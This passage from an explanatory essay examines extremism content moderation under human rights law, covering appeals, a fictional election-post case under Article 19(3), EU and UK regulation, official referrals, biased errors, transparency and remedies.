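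Appeals about upcoming events need a faster route. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. A union announcing a march for Friday would benefit from a similar deadline, and is less likely to have lawyers who can take Meta to court. Platforms couldn't promise everyone such a fast review, but they could move posts that mention an event in the next few days to the front of the review queue.

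The person who hears an appeal should know the dialect of the post and shouldn't see the first decision before reaching their own. Meta doesn't mention appeals in its account of dialect routing. At the error rates in the earlier condolences example, reviewers who don't know the dialect would restore 20 of 100 wrongly removed posts, while reviewers who do would restore 95. If the platform has no reviewer who knows the dialect, it should put the post back up until it finds one, unless the post contains a threat or instructions for violence.

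## Reviewing the system against human rights law

Human rights law offers a way to judge a platform's rule and designation list as well as its software.

### The test in Article 19(3)

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share ideas of all kinds. Under Article 19(3), a government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction is set out in law (legality). The restriction must also aim to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals (legitimate aim), and it must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

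The standard guide to these conditions is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). A law must be public and precise enough for people to know in advance what they may say, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion. A government can never cite the permitted aims to justify silencing advocacy of multi-party democracy or human rights. To prove a restriction necessary, the government must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". To be proportionate, the restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would work.

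A classifier's score does little to meet the government's burden of proof, because even a score of 0.9 is only evidence that a post resembles past violations, not that it threatens anyone.

The Committee also warns that offences such as "praising" or "glorifying" terrorism need clear definitions, so that they don't interfere unnecessarily with free expression. In one case it found that national security did not justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute and called for a national strike.

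The Covenant binds every branch of a state, including local authorities. States must also protect people from private companies that impair their freedom of expression, as far as the right can apply between private parties. In most of Europe, people can rely on a similar test in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and take their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

### A post about an election result

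Suppose the fictional Harbour Party has just won 31 of 120 seats in its country's parliament. A neighbouring country has banned the party as a terrorist organisation because its armed wing bombs police stations. A user in that neighbouring country, who has no ties to the party, writes: "Thirty-one seats! The Harbour Party's best result ever. Voters have finally been heard." The police order the platform to remove the post under a law against supporting banned groups.

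Legality depends on how clearly the law is written. If it prohibits "any public expression of support for a listed group" and the government publishes the list, the law may be clear enough, though very broad, because the user could have known the post was risky. A ban on "sympathy for extremism" that doesn't define the phrase would fail, because nobody could tell whether it covered congratulations on an election result.

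Preventing bombings is a legitimate aim, but reducing the party's popularity is not, even if ministers describe it as protecting national security. Courts rarely reject a government's stated aim, however, so most cases depend on whether the restriction was necessary.

To show necessity, the government has to explain how this post contributes to a threat. The user doesn't mention the bombings, recruit anyone or raise money. The government could argue that celebrating the party's electoral success makes the whole organisation look respectable and helps the armed wing find recruits. But the same argument would apply to a newspaper's report of the result, so it doesn't show that this post is dangerous. The answer could be different if the armed wing's commander published the same words beside a picture of a bombed police station. According to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the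 European Court considers a statement's content, context and potential impact, and who made it.

Even if the post carried some risk, the government would have to consider milder measures. If people replied with threats, for example, the platform could remove the replies and leave the post up. Deleting the post worldwide and adding a strike to the account would be especially hard to justify.

The order therefore fails on necessity. Small changes to the facts would produce a different result or a different reason for it.

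| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The post adds "and the bombs got us here" | Removal may be justified, because the post now celebrates violence |
| The post links to a fund for the armed wing | Blocking the link is justified, but deleting the rest may be unnecessary |
| The law bans undefined "sympathy for extremism" | The order fails on legality |
| Ministers admit that they want to weaken the party before an election | The order fails on legitimate aim |

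Two European Court rulings on Basque separatism support treating a ban on a group separately from a ban on speech about it. In 2009 the Court accepted Spain's dissolution of Batasuna, a party linked to the armed group ETA. But in *Erkizia Almandoz v. Spain* (2021), it found that Spain had violated a separatist politician's freedom of expression by convicting him over a speech at a tribute to a dead ETA member. The speech had not incited violence. The Court gives less protection to praise of attacks. In 2008 it upheld a French cartoonist's fine for a drawing that celebrated the September 2001 attacks and appeared two days after them.

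Similarly, when the Court of Appeal called the British ban on Palestine Action proportionate, it was ruling on the ban as a whole, not on whether a platform should delete a particular supporter's post.

### What companies owe their users

The Covenant doesn't bind Meta or YouTube directly, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights do address companies. The Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, investigate the effects of their own work, and help put right any harm they cause. This responsibility applies even where national law demands less. If national law conflicts with human rights, a company should comply with the law but look for ways to respect those rights as far as it can.

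Nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring the Principles, which work mainly through voluntary commitments, audits such as BSR's, and public pressure. ARTICLE 19 and 11 other groups relied on them in a 2024 letter to Meta, which called for human rights assessments of its work in Israel and Palestine, both regularly and after each crisis. The groups also wanted Meta to involve Palestinian civil society in designing its policies, not just consult a few trusted partners.

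In a 2018 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur (independent expert) on freedom of expression, argued that companies should base their content rules on human rights law. Article 19(3) needs some adaptation to apply to companies. A platform's rules are not laws, but the platform can make them public and precise. Its aims may include keeping advertisers happy, which is not one of the aims listed in the treaty. It may also have free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the US Constitution can protect a platform's choices about which posts to include in its feeds.

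A small gardening forum could therefore reasonably ban all party politics, but the same ban would be much harder to defend on Facebook, where many people follow public affairs. In its July 2026 recommendations, EFF asks companies to assess how their moderation affects human rights and to publish the results. But it also asks policymakers not to dictate platforms' technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

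Under this test, Meta's published rule on "unclear references" goes further than preventing violence requires. If the Harbour Party were in Tier 1, Meta could use the rule to remove the post about the party's election result, even though the post doesn't glorify violence. The ban on recruiting and fundraising for listed groups is much easier to justify.

### Laws that encourage automation

The three main European laws on this subject all give companies reasons to automate moderation, and all include some protection against the results. None of them simply orders every platform to run an extremism classifier.

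| Law | Pressure to automate | Protection for users |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Removal within one hour of an official order | Hosts can't be forced to use automated tools |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risk of spreading illegal content | Users get reasons for removals, and software alone can't decide their complaints |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must limit illegal content, and Ofcom can require approved detection technology | Platforms must have "particular regard" to lawful expression |

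The EU regulation, which has applied since June 2022, lets national authorities order any company that hosts users' posts in the EU to remove terrorist content within one hour. A company that persistently misses this deadline can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If a company receives two orders within 12 months, however many posts it hosts, an authority can designate it as "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take further measures.

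The company can choose measures that don't involve software, but if it does use software, it must provide safeguards such as human oversight. A small company can't easily staff a night shift to avoid a second order, so it has a strong incentive to filter broadly. FRA found that the prospect of designation can lead companies to remove too much. X's *TERREG Report 2025* also describes "partially automated tooling" for processing orders, which is different from using a classifier to find posts.

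The regulation's exemption for journalism, research and controversial opinions is part of its definition of terrorist content, so an authority that orders the removal of an exempt post is breaking the law. British protection is weaker for supporters of a banned group, because the duty to consider free expression covers only expression "within the law". Platforms also need only reasonable grounds to treat a post as illegal, which is well below the standard of proof for a criminal conviction.

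The Digital Services Act covers platforms' own rules as well as illegal content. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that its strictest duties apply to services that about 10 per cent of the EU's population visit each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to that group. The largest platforms must publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language of the EU's member states. This could reveal poor performance in Maltese, but the requirement does not cover Arabic or Kurdish.

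When Poland challenged EU copyright rules in 2022, the EU's highest court also said that a filter which can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Extremism is usually harder to recognise than a copied song, so this reasoning would be a serious obstacle to any EU law that required platforms to use an unreliable classifier to delete extremist posts. The ruling is less useful against a company that chooses to use such a classifier voluntarily.

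### Definitions that officials find unclear

In December 2018, Kaye and two other UN special rapporteurs, Joseph Cannataci and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, wrote to the EU about its draft regulation. They warned that the regulation would reach beyond criminal content and asked for a narrower definition of terrorist content. Earlier that year, Ní Aoláin had written to Facebook that its definition of terrorism was too broad. She found this particularly worrying when governments were labelling their opponents as terrorists.

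EU lawmakers responded by tying the definition more closely to criminal law and adding safeguards, but the people who use it still find it hard to apply. For a report published in January 2026, FRA interviewed 62 officials, company staff and outside experts. Most of the officials wanted a clearer definition. Courts developed their understanding of terrorist offences in trials, where they can examine a defendant's intent. Officials working through a queue of posts have little chance to examine intent, and classifiers have even less.

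The term "glorification" caused the most difficulty. The regulation covers content that advocates terrorist acts by glorifying them, if it creates a danger that someone will commit such acts. Some officials told FRA that their national law had no concept of glorification and that they wouldn't know how to apply it. Others found it easy to apply only when a post concerned a recognised terrorist group or a specific past attack.

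Officials reply, reasonably, that they leave doubtful cases alone. One told FRA that they don't act against political opinions and are therefore "on safe territory". Some also valued a broad definition because they could adapt it to national circumstances. Their caution may well mean that they order platforms to remove few political posts, although FRA had to rely on officials' accounts of their own work. But the legality condition applies to the powers the law gives officials, however sensibly the current ones use them. The critics are right on this point, and FRA has asked the Commission to consider revising the reference to glorification.

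Some of the outside experts proposed a narrower list of material that platforms should remove whatever its purpose, such as images of beheadings. This list would be clearer, but platforms following it would also remove evidence of war crimes, including videos like those the Syrian Archive preserves. A better definition would cover less political opinion and still protect people who document violence.

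### Removal before a hearing

A company can't refuse an EU removal order on the grounds that it thinks the post is legal. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), it can contest the content assessment only after it has taken the post down. Few EU countries involve courts in issuing the orders. In the others, police, intelligence services, prosecutors or media regulators may make the decision.

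The case for acting before a hearing is strongest when a video is spreading quickly. Waiting a week for a hearing on the Christchurch video would have made a removal order almost pointless. Victims also have rights, and footage of a murder can violate the dignity of the person killed and hurt their family again each time it reappears. FRA notes that terrorist content can affect the right to life and is increasingly aimed at children and young adults. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre that helped evaluate the regulation, points out that terrorists use the internet to radicalise people, plan attacks and raise money. According to EU Monitor, the amount of terrorist content online grew after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

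French rulings show how much safeguards matter. In June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down a national one-hour removal rule, partly because officials alone would decide what was terrorist content and a company couldn't get a judge's decision before the deadline. In August 2022 it upheld the law applying the EU regulation in France, under which companies and users can get a court ruling within 72 hours of a challenge. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the French rules again before the Council of State in November 2023, and the case was still pending when FRA wrote its report.

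Fast removal is justified for attackers' livestreams, specific threats and bomb-making instructions, because an hour's delay can do irreversible harm, while a platform can restore a wrongly removed video later. But the regulation also covers posts that rarely become more dangerous within a day, such as congratulations on an election result or even an essay defending a past attack. An independent judge could rule on such posts before the platform removes anything. FRA's proposal is more modest and would let companies with a justified doubt challenge an order before complying.

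### Requests that carry no legal order

Authorities can also ask a platform to check a post against its own rules, which is called a referral. The Commission adopted its evaluation of the regulation on 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) gives the figures for July 2023 to October 2026.

| | Removal orders | Referrals |
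|---|---|---|
| Total | More than 3,400 | Almost 190,000 |
| Average per month | 85 | 4,750 |
| Platform must comply | Yes | No |
| Covered by the regulation's safeguards | Yes | No |

About 98 per cent of the requests were referrals, which lack the regulation's safeguards. If 1 per cent of orders and 1 per cent of referrals concerned permitted posts, there would be 34 mistaken orders and 1,900 mistaken referrals. Platforms can reject referrals, but FRA heard that the prospect of a formal order leads some companies to comply without a meaningful assessment.

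An earlier British case shows how this can affect lawful expression. After a referral from London's Metropolitan Police, Meta removed drill music, a style of rap, because it allegedly contained a threat. In 2022 the Oversight Board overturned the decision, finding too little evidence of a credible threat. The case concerned gang violence rather than terrorism, but the police used the same kind of request.

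Authorities say referrals are quicker and more practical than orders, and that the platform makes the final decision. Referrals give platforms useful information, and banning them would make it harder to report real propaganda. But a voluntary system works only if platforms feel free to refuse. Authorities could make refusal easier by promising not to follow up with an order unless the post clearly meets the legal definition. They could also publish the number of referrals each platform rejects. Secret requests allow a government to obtain removals it might not be able to justify in court. Access Now, a digital rights group, criticised BSR's audit for ignoring the requests Meta receives from Israel's Cyber Unit.

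The European Commission called the regulation effective, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). In data up to April 2025, platforms had removed content in 92 per cent of the cases in which they received an order. The figure measures how often platforms complied, not whether the orders targeted the right content, so it could be just as high if every order had targeted a peaceful protest.

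Official requests also account for a very small share of removals, since Facebook alone removed tens of millions of pieces of terrorist propaganda in 2022. The regulation may therefore affect peaceful speech most through the filters that companies run to avoid orders, and the published figures don't measure that effect.

### Unequal errors and missed threats

According to FRA, authorities and companies concentrate on jihadist content, and Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal. Some people may stop posting because they fear losing their accounts or attracting the attention of counter-terrorism authorities, and counts of removed posts would not include the posts they decided not to write.

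Access Now objected to BSR's description of Meta's bias as unintentional, arguing that civil society groups had warned Meta for years, so its failure to act couldn't be unintentional. This overstates the point, because a company can know about a harm without wanting it. But unintended bias can still be discrimination, because the UN Human Rights Committee has long treated discrimination as a matter of effect as well as purpose. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that knows it is causing harm should act to stop it, whether or not it intended the harm.

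Governments reply that it is reasonable to issue more orders against jihadist terrorism because it is a leading security threat in Europe. That threat can justify searching harder for jihadist propaganda, but it can't justify tolerating more mistakes about peaceful posts in Arabic than in French, since people who write obituaries and protest notices in Arabic are not part of it.

The focus on jihadism also means other violent groups get less scrutiny. FRA reports growing concern about right-wing terrorism, but authorities issue few orders against such content, and platforms often give it limited attention. Victims of right-wing attacks have as much right to protection as anyone else. Removing too little of one group's content and too much of another's can therefore be parts of the same discrimination. The remedy for both is to judge posts by the same standard, whatever their ideology or language.

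### How much can stay secret

People can't check whether a restriction is lawful if they don't know which rule, list or authority caused it. The regulation requires authorities to publish basic information about removal orders but not about referrals. Companies' reports often use different definitions of terrorist content and don't separate the results by language. Some large companies refused to speak to FRA's researchers.

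In its 2024 letter, ARTICLE 19 asked Meta to publish its designation list, its criteria for adding names, and the precision and recall of its Hebrew classifier. Meta has argued that publishing the list could help banned groups evade enforcement and put its employees at risk. The argument about evasion has some force, because an extremist group that knew which images were in a matching bank, or which words raised a classifier's score, could edit its propaganda to avoid detection.

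The argument for secrecy is much weaker for error rates. Knowing that a classifier has 80 per cent precision in Palestinian Arabic doesn't help a group evade it. There is also little reason to hide names that Meta has copied from public government lists. Meta could publish most of the names it adds itself and let an independent auditor examine any that it needs to keep secret for safety reasons. Users would then know which groups the rule covers, as the legality condition requires of a law, without learning how to avoid detection.

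### Remedies that people can use

EU law lets people contest an official removal order in court, and an authority in the country where the company is established can review an order from abroad. But when FRA did its research, nobody had yet used the right to go to court. A user may not learn that an order caused the removal, may have to sue in another country, and may win only after the post has lost its relevance. Companies have little reason to go to court over someone else's post.

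The absence of court cases could also mean that officials chose their targets well. FRA's finding doesn't rule that out, since the first orders were issued only in 2023 and FRA held its interviews in the second half of 2024. Independent reviewers could test this better by examining a random sample of orders and referrals, including those that nobody challenged.

The Digital Services Act gives users a more accessible way to challenge platforms' own decisions, by taking disputes to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The centre received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over 12,000 were eligible for review, according to Courthouse News. The number of eligible cases per month grew ninefold over that period. The centre found that platforms had deleted legitimate posts and left up hateful ones.

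The growth in complaints shows that people want an outside review, but complaints could have grown even if moderation didn't get worse, because more users may have discovered the service. The review bodies can't force a platform to accept their decisions, and they don't help users in Britain or the many other countries without an equivalent law.

The EU is trying to make complaints easier. Meta will give Facebook and Instagram users in the EU easily accessible ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered the agreement on 3 December. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that a day later,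 the Commission invited evidence for an evaluation of the Digital Services Act that will examine complaint systems and outside dispute bodies.

EFF goes further and wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, civil society standards under which companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. This standard for automation is sound, and companies could meet it by publishing test results for political speech in each language. But a human appeal is valuable only if the reviewer knows the dialect and has time to read the post.

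Platforms reasonably argue that they can't provide careful human review for every one of millions of removals, but most users never appeal, and platforms can reduce the number of appeals further by making fewer doubtful removals. Official orders could be reviewed before they reach the platform, as in some EU countries, where a second authority must approve them. FRA found that this works as a safeguard only if the second authority is independent, has the relevant expertise and can see enough of the evidence to disagree.
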